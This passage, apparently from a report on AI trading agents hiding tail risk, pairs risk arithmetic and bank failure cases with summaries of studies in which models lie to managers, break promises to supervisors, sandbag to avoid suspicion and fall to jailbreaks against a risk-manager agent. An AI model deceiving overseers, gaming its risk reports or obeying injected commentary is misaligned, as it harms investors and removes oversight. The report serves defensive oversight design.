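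An investor has $100 and values every doubling of wealth equally. The investor can buy wealth separately in each of three possible outcomes. The limit allows at most a 1% probability that wealth falls below $95.

| Outcome | Probability | Price today of $1 in this outcome | Best plan without the limit | Best plan with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 50% | $0.35 | $143 | $120 |
| Slump | 49% | $0.60 | $82 | $95 |
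| Crash | 1% | $0.05 | $20 | $17 |

To comply, the investor has to raise wealth in the slump from $82 to $95. The investor pays for this by accepting less wealth in the other two outcomes, so the loss in the crash grows. The limit does not require raising wealth in the crash to $95 as well, which would cost another $3.90 today, so the investor has complied fully without deceiving anyone.

Basak and Shapiro proposed limiting the expected size of losses instead. The difference between limiting the size of losses and limiting their probability still matters for new designs. *Autonomous AI Agents for Option Hedging* (2026) warns that deep hedging may allow a speculative component, and proposes an objective based on the probability of a shortfall as a safer alternative. But that probability does not depend on the size of the shortfall, so unless the penalty also grows with size, the agent has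 the same reason as the investor above to leave crash losses uncovered.

An agent can exploit this gap only if it can make suitable trades. Chen and colleagues trained some of their agents on VaR at 95%, and those agents' CVaR also improved, by 1.9 points on a tail loss of about 80. The agents could trade only the index, within fixed bounds, so they could not sell options on the rare outcomes beyond the threshold. An agent with access to an options market would have more room to exploit a VaR limit.

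### From hedging programs to language models

The hedging agents are small networks trained for one task, but many agents that retail customers now use are language models, which receive their objective as an instruction. A customer who asks for steady gains and low volatility is roughly asking for a high Sharpe ratio, and selling options is one of the best ways to get one. None of the hedging experiments shows whether a language model would respond by selling puts.

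There is some general evidence that language models learn to exploit flawed objectives. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, one of which involves a proxy metric, a measure that stands in for the real goal. Models trained on these games by reinforcement learning often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. This makes the first explanation plausible for language models, but the evidence for the hedging programs is much more direct.

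### Picking the agents with the best records

An operator can also end up with hidden tail exposure when no agent has learned to seek it. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 agents for three years, with $1 million each, and keeps the 20 with the highest Sharpe ratios. Of the 1,000 agents, 950 are ordinary traders with some skill. The other 50 sell crash insurance and have the same returns as the hypothetical agent in the previous section, which loses 60% of its account in a crash. Assume for now that their crashes are independent. All returns are net of the risk-free rate.

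| | Ordinary traders | Sellers of crash insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Number at the start | 950 | 50 |
| Monthly return | 0.5% on average | 0.4% on average, or −60% in a crash |
| Monthly standard deviation | 2% | 0.3% without a crash |
| True annual Sharpe ratio | 0.87 | −0.05 |
| Expected number without a crash after three years | 950 | 37 |
| Typical measured Sharpe ratio of those agents | 0.87 | 4.6 |
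| Expected number among the best 20 | 0 | 20 |

About 75% of the sellers, or 37 of the 50, get through the three years without a crash. Luck spreads out the ordinary traders' measured Sharpe ratios, with a standard error of about 0.6, so the best of the 950 should reach roughly 3. More than 20 of the surviving sellers will be above that. All of the agents the firm keeps are sellers, which made up 5% of the original group and are the only agents that lose money in the long run.

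The firm would do better to rank its agents by total return, but only if it also controls leverage. The surviving sellers gained about 15% over the three years, too little to reach the top 20. With three times the leverage, they would have gained about 54%, and an expected 11 or 12 of them would have ranked in the top 20. At that leverage, a crash would wipe out the account and leave a debt equal to 80% of its pre-crash value.

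The firm's risk depends on whether the agents tend to crash together. If their crashes are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one of the 20 agents will crash within a year, giving the firm a relatively cheap warning. But agents that sell insurance on the same market are more likely to crash at the same time. In the extreme case, where all 20 always crash together, the firm has a 91% chance of a year with no warning and a 9% chance of losing about $14 million in a single month.

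Selection should eventually work against such agents, but few operators would wait that long before choosing a winner. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a population of copies of one AI agent that all follow the same policy and face the same conditions. Selection in the model favours whatever makes the population grow fastest over the long run. Having more copies does not reduce the risk, because the same event can eliminate all of them. By this standard the crash sellers should die out, because their accounts shrink by about 0.3% a month in the long run. However, the average wait for a crash is 125 months.

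The arithmetic is secure, but its practical importance depends on how many sellers are in the initial group and how operators choose, which are harder to establish. The problem can arise without 1,000 live accounts. A developer makes the same kind of selection by trying 1,000 versions of a prompt on historical data from a calm period and keeping the one with the best Sharpe ratio. Retail customers do the same when they copy whichever agent has the smoothest record.

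### Deliberate concealment

*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, Apollo Research, 2023) describes the best-known experiment on a deceptive trading agent. OpenAI's GPT-4 managed a simulated portfolio for an invented firm. The firm was doing badly, and the model was under pressure to improve its results. It then received a tip about an unannounced merger. The model knew that management disapproved of insider trading, but it often made the trade anyway and gave its manager a false reason, though nobody had instructed it to deceive.

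The experiment showed that a model could lie to its manager about a trade without being trained or told to. We can infer little from it about how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers built the scenario to create the temptation, and GPT-4 is now an old model. GPT-4 concealed its reason for buying, not the position itself, which anyone with the brokerage records could have seen.

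Later work has examined more closely why a model might mislead the people who check it. During reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated one, scores the model's output. Whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that has learned to please the grader behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart.

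Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and faced a task they could complete only by using it.

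| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. A firm that tested it under those conditions would have formed a very favourable impression.

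The companion post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes a second test, closer to risk reporting, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. Its behaviour again depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, with a small gap for the early version and a large one for the late version.

How widely this applies is uncertain. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. Both results can be right, since the models and their training differ.

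*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) may help explain such differences. It offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more diverse training is one such pressure, making reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

Neither Højmark and colleagues nor van der Weij and colleagues tested financial risk-taking, so applying their work to a trading agent requires a further inference. If the agent has learned to satisfy whatever scores it, and it is scored on a risk report, it has a reason to make the report look good. It could reduce the risk, move the risk to where the report does not measure it, or falsify the report. The experiments don't show which it would choose.

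AI models have also shown signs of concealment outside tests designed to measure it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists downplaying issues among the things current AIs routinely do to score well. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, and it submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A trading agent that reasoned like this might smooth its returns to avoid attention.

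As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of a deployed AI agent deliberately hiding tail exposure. AI agents trading real money have used heavy leverage and had positions liquidated, but a visible loss is not evidence of concealment. The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring, because retail brokers opened their accounts to agents just months ago, and an agent that successfully hid a short put would look profitable until the market fell. Even after the fall, an investigator would need the agent's reasoning, or reports that contradict the broker's records, to tell deception from error. For now, when an agent turns out to hold tail exposure, a flawed objective or a badly chosen track record is a more likely explanation than deception.

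## Keeping the agent out of its own risk report

A search for hidden tail exposure starts with a complete list of what the agent owns and owes, at prices it did not choose. If the agent supplies that list itself, its operator cannot tell a sound report from a mistaken or false one. The operator or an independent risk function can build the list and protect it in five steps:

1. List every account the agent can use, the mandate that sets out what it may do there, and every tool it can call.
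2. Take positions, cash, debts and open orders directly from the broker, the bank or the custodian (the firm that holds the assets).
3. Value the positions with prices from a source the agent can neither choose nor edit.
4. Compare the result with the agent's own books every day, and have someone else explain each difference.
5. Require approval from outside the trading operation for any change to a risk model, an assumption or a limit.

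Trading firms already do most of this with human traders. The three failures below show what can happen when a step is missing or weak.

### Accounts, mandates and positions

The list of accounts should come from the operator's own records of the accounts it opened and the access keys it issued. The operator can check the list against cash movements. Every transfer out of a known account should either go to another known account or pay a bill that somebody can produce. A transfer to anywhere else means the list is incomplete.

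An agent's tools matter as much as its accounts. An agent that can only send orders to one broker cannot alter a risk report, but one that can also edit the price file, write to the risk database or start other agents may be able to, even if nobody intended this.

A written mandate should state what each portfolio is for. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of the bank's spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that work like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts. The bank described the portfolio as a hedge, but according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), it could not produce documents showing which risks the portfolio hedged or how anyone had decided its size. The bank's main regulator first saw the portfolio named in a routine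 January 2012 report. By then, the net face value of its contracts had grown from $4 billion to $51 billion in a year.

The broker's records are much better evidence of an agent's positions than the agent's own records. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks evidence about trading agents much as an auditor would, with the agent's own explanation at the bottom and confirmation from an exchange, broker or blockchain at the top. In the paper's invented example, an agent's records show 3,000 shares while the broker's statement shows 2,800. The gap could come from an order that the broker only partly filled or from an error in the agent's memory. The agent can suggest an explanation, but somebody else should confirm it.

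The daily comparison should cover profit as well as positions. Suppose the listed positions should have gained $10,000 today, but the account gained $14,000. The other $4,000 might be a late dividend or the premium from selling a put that is missing from the list.

Ren and colleagues describe an experiment, *TradeTrap*, in which researchers altered an agent's record of its portfolio and other components, one at a time. Small changes led to extremely concentrated positions and large losses without setting off the risk controls. The survey found no study that planted errors in an agent's books and then checked them against a broker's records. The case for daily reconciliation rests mainly on long experience with human traders, and nobody has measured how much it would catch with AI agents.

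### Reports that pass through the manager's hands

About 114 institutional investors, including pension funds for teachers and bus drivers, invested about $11 billion in Structured Alpha, an options strategy sold by Allianz Global Investors. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2022), charged the firm and three of its managers with hiding the strategy's risk from at least January 2016 to March 2020.

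One of the risk reports gave the loss in a market crash as 42.1505489755747%. The managers deleted the first 2, so investors read 4.1505489755747%. They also changed a one-day loss of 18.2607085709004% to 9.2607085709004% by halving the 18.

The original crash figure, a 42% loss, was a fair warning. When markets fell in March 2020, investors lost more than $5 billion, or roughly 45% of the money they had put in. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, since the 42% came from one scenario in one report, but an investor who expected to lose 42% in a crash would have been much better prepared than one who expected to lose 4%.

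The managers changed these figures after they were calculated. The altered numbers kept all thirteen decimal places of the originals, so anyone comparing the two versions would have seen the change immediately. An investor with the positions from the custodian could also have recalculated the loss.

In step 2, both the positions and the results calculated from them should therefore reach the reader without passing through the manager. An AI agent that summarises its own risk report for its operator has the same opportunity to change the figures as the Structured Alpha managers had, and it could drop a digit by mistake as easily as on purpose. The summary may be convenient, but the operator should also get the original figures directly from the risk system.

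The firm admitted defrauding investors and, with its parent company, agreed to pay them over $5 billion in restitution. The SEC (2025) later announced final judgments against the three managers, who received probation and industry bars and forfeited a total of about $32.6 million. Such penalties give human managers a reason not to alter a report. It is unclear whether anything comparable would deter an AI agent, so its operator has to rely more on making alteration impossible.

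### Prices the traders chose

A trader with an accurate list of positions can still hide a loss by choosing the prices used to value them. Dealers quote one price to buy a credit derivative and a higher price to sell it. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office had usually valued its derivatives near the midpoint of these two prices. As losses grew in early 2012, it began to pick more favourable prices within the range.

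By 16 March, the portfolio's reported losses for the year were $161 million. At midpoint prices, they would have been $593 million. A junior trader tracked the difference in a spreadsheet for five days, and the head trader told him in a recorded call that the situation was "getting idiotic".

Nearly all of these prices were individually plausible, so they were hard to challenge. In May, the bank's controller calculated that using midpoint prices would have added about $500 million to the reported losses, but still largely upheld the valuations. By then, the problem had come to light because JPMorgan's own investment bank valued identical derivatives differently and the firms on the other side of the trades objected. Disputes over how much collateral was due reached $690 million.

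The deputy chief risk officer then told the Chief Investment Office to value its positions the way the investment bank did, using midpoints from an independent pricing service. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, this ended the mispricing. In July, the bank added $660 million to its reported losses for the first quarter.

An operator should therefore fix the pricing rule in advance and check which way the agent's valuations differ from it. Honest errors should favour the trader about half the time. If an agent holds 100 positions and values 90 of them above an independent midpoint, the pattern suggests bias even if no single price looks wrong. Margin calls are also useful evidence, because a broker that asks for more collateral than the agent's valuations imply is probably using different prices.

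### A new model with an old limit

The JPMorgan portfolio also shows why step 5 has to cover models and limits together. In January 2012, the Chief Investment Office exceeded its $95 million VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit for four days. The chief executive and the chief risk officer approved temporarily increasing the bank's limit to $140 million. Meanwhile, the office was waiting for approval of a new VaR model, which took effect at the end of the month.

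| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| VaR on 27 January | $132 million | $66 million |
| VaR on 6 April | $192 million | $68 million |
| Limit for the Chief Investment Office | $95 million | $95 million |

The new model halved the reported risk on its first day. Over the next ten weeks, the old model's figure would have risen by $60 million, while the new model's rose by $2 million. The portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first quarter, but the office never exceeded its VaR limit again.

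The analyst who designed the new model worked with the traders and had never built a VaR model before. He said the manager who oversaw the trading had pressed him to finish quickly. JPMorgan normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months, but this time it did very little testing. The analyst then operated the model himself, typing data into spreadsheets every day. The bank later found several errors, one of which had probably halved the model's estimate of volatility.

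The bank would have needed a lower limit even if the new model had been flawless. The reported VaR of the same positions had fallen by half, so the bank would have had to cut the limit from $95 million to about $47.5 million to keep it equally strict. Someone recommended cutting it to $70 million, which was equivalent to about $140 million under the old model and so still looser than before. The bank didn't make even that cut.

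The argument for replacing the old model was reasonable. Losses should have exceeded its VaR on 12 or 13 days a year, but the analyst said they had not done so once in the previous year. The old model may well have been too cautious for a calm market. A reviewer cannot reject every change that lowers reported risk, but can insist on running both models side by side and adjusting the limit to match. If the change comes during a breach, the trader should first get back under the limit as measured by the old model. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended investigating any model that substantially lowers reported risk.

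Expected shortfall would not have solved the problem. According to a regulator who supervised JPMorgan, the bank calculated its "VaR" by averaging the worst 33 of the previous 264 days, so the figure was already a kind of expected shortfall. That measure may be harder for traders to game with options, but it offers no protection if their own analyst can rewrite the model.

JPMorgan also had a risk measure that the traders did not control. It estimated how much the portfolio could lose over a year in stressed markets, and in late February that estimate was $6.3 billion. A risk manager in the Chief Investment Office dismissed it as "garbage", and the people who received the result ignored it. The eventual loss was at least $6.2 billion. The close match is partly luck, because the measure describes a very bad year and is not a forecast, but it was a better guide than a VaR of $68 million.

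### Assumptions in a treasury model

Silicon Valley Bank is the closest precedent for a treasury agent, because its failure involved no exotic trades or secret positions. The bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and invested much of the money in long-dated mortgage securities backed by the US government or its agencies. These carried little risk of default but would lose value if interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* notes that the bank carried most of them at cost, so its balance sheet did not reflect a fall in their market price. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, which gave customers a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

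The bank tracked this danger with the economic value of equity, which is the present value of its assets minus the present value of its debts. To estimate how higher interest rates would change this measure, a bank needs the duration of its assets and of its debts. Duration is roughly the percentage by which their value falls when rates rise by one percentage point. A bond's duration follows mostly from its payment dates, but for a deposit that the customer can withdraw at any time, somebody has to assume how long the money will stay.

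An invented bank has $100 billion of assets and $90 billion of deposits, so its equity is $10 billion. Its assets have a duration of four years, and interest rates rise by two percentage points. Deposits that pay little interest become more valuable to the bank when rates rise, as long as the customers stay. This offsets some of the loss that higher rates cause on the assets.

| Assumed duration of deposits | Loss on assets | Offset from deposits | Net loss |
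|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $8 billion | $3.6 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 4 years | $8 billion | $7.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Zero, because customers leave at once | $8 billion | $0 | $8 billion |

The bank can cut its reported loss by more than 80% without selling any bonds if it changes the assumption from two years to four.

Silicon Valley Bank did something similar. According to the Federal Reserve, it had exceeded its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, while rates were rising, its managers lengthened the assumed duration of deposits, even though higher rates tend to make customers move their money sooner. They relied on a consultant's study and their own analysis, but the bank had little relevant history because many of the deposits were new. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* concludes that the change made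 the risk look smaller without reducing it. During the same period, the bank was removing hedges against rising rates because they would have reduced its income if rates fell.

The managers also changed the bank's liquidity stress test, which estimated whether it could meet withdrawals in a crisis. In August and September 2022, the test showed shortfalls of about $18 billion over 30 days and $23 billion over 90 days. In October, they adopted milder assumptions about undrawn loans and payments within the day, which lowered the 30-day requirement by about $8 billion and $5 billion respectively but gave the bank no additional cash. The Federal Reserve could not establish why they did this.

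Few people outside management were in a position to object. The board's formal statement of acceptable risk covered only how a gradual one-percentage-point fall in interest rates would affect near-term income. Breaches of the longer-term limit went to the board's risk committee, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board knew about them. Bloomberg Law's *SVB’s 10-K omitted voluntary risk metric it had used for a decade* reported that the bank then dropped the economic-value measure from its last annual report, published 14 days before it collapsed.

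On 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw more than $100 billion the day after that. Together, the two amounts were about 85% of its deposits. In its stress test, the bank had assumed that a large part of the withdrawals in a crisis would come after the first 30 days.

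A treasury agent could make the same mistake with the leasing company described earlier, which has to renew a $40 million loan every month. If the agent assumes that lenders would renew half of the loan in a crisis, the company would need to find $20 million elsewhere. If it assumes 95%, the company would need only $2 million. The agent could accurately cite two years of successful renewals to support the higher figure, but lenders had no reason to refuse during that time. Whoever approves the assumption should ask what happened to similar borrowers in earlier crises, and should be especially careful if the request arrives just after the company has exceeded a limit.

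### An agent that can write the risk code

JPMorgan's analyst spent about two months on his VaR model. An AI agent with access to the risk code could write one in minutes and try a hundred versions in an afternoon. Suppose a portfolio's true VaR is $10 million, and each version's estimate is unbiased, with a typical error of $2 million. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of 100 estimates will be about $5 million. The agent could submit that version with a sensible explanation of every formula. Choosing the lowest estimate understates the risk even if no version contains a bug or a lie.

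The agent's description of its own model may also be too favourable. According to Ren and colleagues, every leading language model in one test was overconfident on prediction-market questions. In another test, on financial classification tasks, the models' explanations of which inputs mattered did not match what had driven their answers. Neither test involved risk models, but an agent that revises a risk model also has to judge and explain its own work. An independent reviewer should rerun the agent's tests instead of relying on its write-up.

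Adding a second agent as risk manager does not necessarily make the review independent. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment on teams of trading agents in which researchers jailbroke the risk manager, or manipulated it into ignoring its instructions. This reversed its decision on more than 95% of the days when an attack was possible. Even without an attacker, two agents built on the same language model may miss the same risks.

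Instructions also restrain an agent less reliably than permissions do. In another test that the survey describes, an agent with direct access to trading accepted all 36 unauthorised actions that researchers tried to get it to take, and one with the rules written into its prompt accepted 20. Separate software that checked each proposed trade against the mandate and the approvals blocked all 36 and allowed all eight legitimate trades. The test was small and involved trades, not risk models, but the same design should work for both. The agent could propose a change to the risk code, but deploying it would require someone else's credentials.

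Investigators may have less evidence about an agent's decisions than about a human trader's. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed events at JPMorgan from nearly 90,000 documents and more than 200 recorded calls and message exchanges, in which traders spoke quite openly about what they were doing. An agent's written reasoning might be equally revealing, but it can differ from the real cause of a decision. The operator should therefore keep a log that the agent cannot edit, recording the data the agent used, its prompt and model version, its orders, its stated reasons and any human approval. Ren and colleagues found no study of trading agents that recorded all of these.

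### Model-risk rules in the United States and Britain

Model-risk rules set out how banks should test and control the models they rely on. For more than a decade, the US standard was SR 11-7, a guidance letter that called for staff independent of a model's developers to validate the model. In April 2026, US regulators replaced it with two documents, SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13. According to Ren and colleagues, both documents exclude generative and agentic AI, which they describe as novel and rapidly evolving. The current US guidance therefore does not cover a language-model agent that changes its own methods.

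This gap is limited, because the guidance presumably still applies to a conventional VaR model that measures an agent's positions. A bank that keeps the agent away from its risk code can therefore rely on that guidance for the most important calculation. It is less clear whether the guidance applies if the agent writes the VaR model.

The British rules cover more. The Bank of England's 2023 model-risk principles for banks apply whatever technology a model uses. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, wrote on 1 April that the principles deliberately include factors relevant to AI and that the Bank intended to build on them during the year. A bank that uses an agent as a model should therefore expect the principles to apply. However, Breeden described no specific requirement for agents that revise their own methods. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee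 had asked for further work on agentic AI in payments and financial markets.

The older rules assume that an approved model will keep behaving the same way until someone deliberately replaces it. This assumption is weaker for agents. In one set of tests that Ren and colleagues cite, the most advanced models repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time. An agent's behaviour can also change when its memory changes or when the supplier updates the language model. A firm that requires approval only for code changes would miss both. Its definition of a change should include changes to the prompt, memory, tools and language model version.

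The US and British documents are written for banks, so a leasing company or a Robinhood customer would have to adopt these practices voluntarily. For the customer, reading the broker's statement instead of the agent's summary is the most useful step and the easiest.

### What the positions leave out

Even accurate positions, independent prices and a sound risk model cannot reveal a rule that adds risk only after losses, like the one Lo's second invented fund follows. Suppose an agent with a $1 million account holds 4,000 shares at $100 each and doubles its holding each time the price falls another $5.

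| Price falls to | Shares held during the fall | Loss during the fall |
|---|---|---|
| $95 | 4,000 | $20,000 |
| $90 | 8,000 | $40,000 |
| $85 | 16,000 | $80,000 |
| $80 | 32,000 | $160,000 |

A calculation based on today's positions would put the loss from a 20% fall at $80,000, but with the doubling rule the loss is $300,000. While the price stays above $95, every daily report would correctly show an account with no debt and $600,000 in cash. The operator can find the rule only in the agent's code, prompt or memory, or by watching what the agent does when prices fall. If the agent decides afresh each time, there may be no written rule.

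The terms of the agent's borrowing can be just as important. A list of positions doesn't show that a broker may raise its margin requirement overnight, or that a bank may cancel a credit line if the company's profits fall. These terms are in contracts, which the operator should collect along with the account statements. No single lender can supply all of this information, as the banks that dealt with the investment firm Archegos discovered in 2021.

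The size of a position relative to its market also matters. JPMorgan's portfolio was so large that its trades moved the prices of the derivatives it held. An agent that owns a tenth of a company's shares cannot expect to sell them all at the price on its statement, even if an independent source supplied that price.

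## Stress-testing the positions

Once an operator has a full list of the agent's positions, at prices the agent did not choose, it can calculate what they would lose in a crash. This calculation, a stress test, needs no track record, so it can reveal a ruinous exposure on the day the agent takes it on. There are four steps:

1. Choose the shocks: severe moves in share prices, volatility, interest rates and anything else the portfolio depends on, all at once.
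2. Reprice every position under each shock.
3. Add the cash that brokers and lenders would demand, and the cost of closing positions when few people want to trade.
4. Compare the loss with the agent's capital, and the demands for cash with the cash it could raise in time.

A common shortcut in risk reports at step 2 is to measure how much the portfolio gains or loses when the market moves by 1%, then multiply by the size of the move being tested. That works for shares but can fail badly for options. Full revaluation instead recalculates the price of each position under the new conditions.

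### A put seller in a 20% crash

A hypothetical agent has $1 million of capital. It sells 50,000 one-month puts with a strike of 90 on a share index that stands at 100. The puts cover $5 million of the index, five times the agent's capital. Interest rates are assumed to be zero.

The price of a put depends partly on implied volatility, which is the amount of future movement that option traders are allowing for. It starts at 20% a year here and usually jumps in a crash. The standard Black–Scholes formula gives the price as

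P = K × N(−d₂) − S × N(−d₁)

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + σ²T/2] ÷ (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

S is the index level, K the strike, σ the implied volatility and T the time left in years. N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| | At the start | Just after a 20% crash |
|---|---|---|
| Index level | 100 | 80 |
| Implied volatility | 20% | 60% |
| d₁ | 1.854 | −0.593 |
| d₂ | 1.796 | −0.767 |
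| Price of one put | $0.073 | $12.17 |
| Price of all 50,000 | $3,670 | $608,400 |

The agent collects $3,670 a month in premiums, or 0.37% of its capital. After the crash it would have to pay $608,400 to buy the puts back, so it has lost about $605,000, which is 60% of its capital and nearly 14 years of premiums. About $498,000 of the loss comes from the fall in the index, and the rest comes from the rise in implied volatility.

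The shortcut gives a loss of $31,900, or 3% of capital. At the start, a one-point fall in the index adds about $0.032 to the value of each put, which costs the agent $1,594 on all 50,000, and the shortcut multiplies that by 20. This understates the loss because the puts become more sensitive as the index falls towards the strike and past it. By the time the index reaches 80, each further point costs the agent about $36,000.

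Some risk systems also account for this change in sensitivity and for the effect of volatility. If they measure both at the start, they predict a loss of about 20%, still only a third of the true loss.

| Fall in the index | Implied volatility afterwards | Loss predicted by the shortcut | Loss under full revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 10% | 40% | 1.6% | 20% |
| 20% | 60% | 3.2% | 60% |
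| 30% | 80% | 4.8% | 106% |

A single order can greatly change these results. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes an agent that sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys one with a strike of $95, for a net premium of $1 a share. On a standard contract of 100 shares, the agent can lose at most $400. If it doesn't buy the second put, it can lose up to $9,900. An attacker might get the agent to skip that protective put by publishing commentary that describes it as a drag on returns.

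Wang and Saxena examined 26 AI systems for trading options and found that 13 could expose an account to unlimited loss, including six of the eight that brokers provide. Robinhood's system cannot, because its order tool does not offer uncovered options. An operator whose agent can sell uncovered options should rerun the stress test whenever the positions change, since a monthly test could leave a new risk undetected for weeks.

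### Margin calls and thin markets

The put seller still has $395,000 after the crash, but it may not be able to keep its positions. Suppose its broker requires capital of at least 10% of the puts' strike value, or $450,000. The agent would need another $55,000, and if it could not find the money, the broker would close the account's positions.

Buying back 50,000 puts during a panic will probably cost more than the formula suggests. If sellers ask for 10% more, the agent pays another $61,000 and its total loss rises to 67%. A forced buyback also makes the loss permanent. An agent that could wait would have kept its whole premium if the index recovered to 90 before the puts expired.

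Very large positions can be much harder to close. The CFTC (2013), which regulates US futures markets, penalised the broker FCStone for failing to supervise an account that two customers controlled. The account had built up more than 2.5 million natural gas option contracts, which the CFTC described as illiquid. When the customers couldn't pay, FCStone had to take over the account and lost about $127 million. An operator should compare each position with the amount that normally trades in a day, and assume a higher cost of closing when the position is many times that amount.

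For a treasury agent, step 4 is often the most important. The leasing company described earlier has little to reprice, so a useful test is to assume that its lenders and its broker all demand cash in the same week, and count the days until the company runs out of money.

### Historical, hypothetical and reverse tests

A historical test applies the market moves of a real crisis to today's positions. These moves are known to be possible, both individually and in combination, because shares, volatility and interest rates did move that way at the same time. But the next crisis may be worse or different. According to CMRA's *Allianz Structured Alpha*, implied volatility in March 2020 rose far beyond the levels used in earlier stress tests of Structured Alpha, the options strategy whose managers falsified its risk reports.

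A hypothetical test uses an invented shock. Only this kind of test can cover a market with a short history or a combination of events that has not happened yet, such as a broker doubling its margin requirement on the day a bank cancels a credit line. But the person who invents the shock can make it too mild, and a manager who dislikes the result can dismiss it as unrealistic.

A reverse stress test starts with a ruinous result and searches for the shocks that would cause it, so nobody has to guess which crisis is coming. It takes more computing than an ordinary stress test, and someone still has to judge which of the shocks are plausible.

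For the put seller, ruin could mean losing all its capital or failing to meet a margin call. The table shows how far the index would have to fall at once to cause each, for three levels of implied volatility after the shock.

| Implied volatility after the shock | All capital lost | Margin call at a 10% requirement | Margin call if the broker raises it to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30.0% | 20.3% | 14.3% |
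| 60% | 29.6% | 18.4% | 10.8% |
| 80% | 28.5% | 15.5% | 5.9% |

The index would have to fall about 30% to wipe out all the capital, whatever happens to volatility. But a 6% fall is enough to trigger a margin call if implied volatility reaches 80% and the broker raises its requirement. An operator who had tested only for large falls in the index would have missed this risk.

All of these conditions are plausible. CMRA notes that the S&P 500 fell by about 34% in roughly five weeks in early 2020, and that the VIX, an index of implied volatility on S&P 500 options, briefly reached 85.5. We would therefore run the reverse test first and use history to judge its results.

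### Hiding between the scenarios

An agent that knows the list of scenarios can choose positions that lose money only between them. Suppose the operator tests for falls of exactly 10%, 20% and 30%. The agent, again with $1 million, sells 200,000 puts with a strike of 90, buys 400,000 with a strike of 85 and sells 200,000 with a strike of 80. At 20% implied volatility, this package brings in about $13,000 for one month, or 1.3% of capital.

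| Fall in the index by expiry | Result before the premium |
|---|---|
| 10% | $0 |
| 12.5% | −$500,000 |
| 15% | −$1,000,000 |
| 17.5% | −$500,000 |
| 20% | $0 |
| 30% | $0 |

The agent would lose all of its capital in a 15% fall, yet the three tests show no loss at expiry. Repricing the package immediately after each shock does not help much, because the largest of the three losses is about 17% of capital at the volatilities in the earlier table.

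A program that maximises income while keeping losses small in three scenarios may well find this package without intending to deceive, much like the investor in Basak and Shapiro's model.

Keeping the scenarios secret is the easiest defence, but it can become less effective if the operator blocks trades that fail the test, because the agent can learn from which trades get through. Changing the scenarios at random is better. If the operator picks a fall at random between 0% and 30% and values the package at expiry, it has a one in six chance of finding a loss of more than half the capital. The chance rises to 84% with ten independent picks and 97% with 20.

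Searching is better still when the portfolio depends on one market. The operator can test every whole-percentage move from 1% to 30%, which takes only 30 calculations per date and is certain to find the worst loss among them. With 20 markets that can each move in ten ways, there are 10²⁰ combinations, so the operator needs a program that searches only some of them and can miss the worst one.

Counting an agent's options is a useful backup to the scenarios. Whatever the scenarios show, someone should ask why this agent has bought or sold 800,000 options, covering $80 million of the index, with only $1 million of capital.

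### Testing the trading rule

All the tests so far hold the agent's positions fixed, so they miss any rule that adds risk after losses, like the doubling rule described earlier.

Suppose the put seller follows a rule for recovering from small losses. When the index has fallen by 5%, the agent buys back its puts and sells twice as many, with a strike 10% below the new index level. The index drops to 95 and implied volatility rises to 30%. Then, before the agent or its broker can react, the index drops to 80 and implied volatility rises to 60%. The whole fall takes a few days, so the calculation ignores the passage of time.

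| | Agent leaves its puts alone | Agent follows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Puts outstanding at the start | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Loss when the index reaches 95 | $61,000 | $61,000 |
| Puts outstanding after that | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Further loss when the index reaches 80 | $544,000 | $845,000 |
| Total loss | $605,000 | $906,000 |

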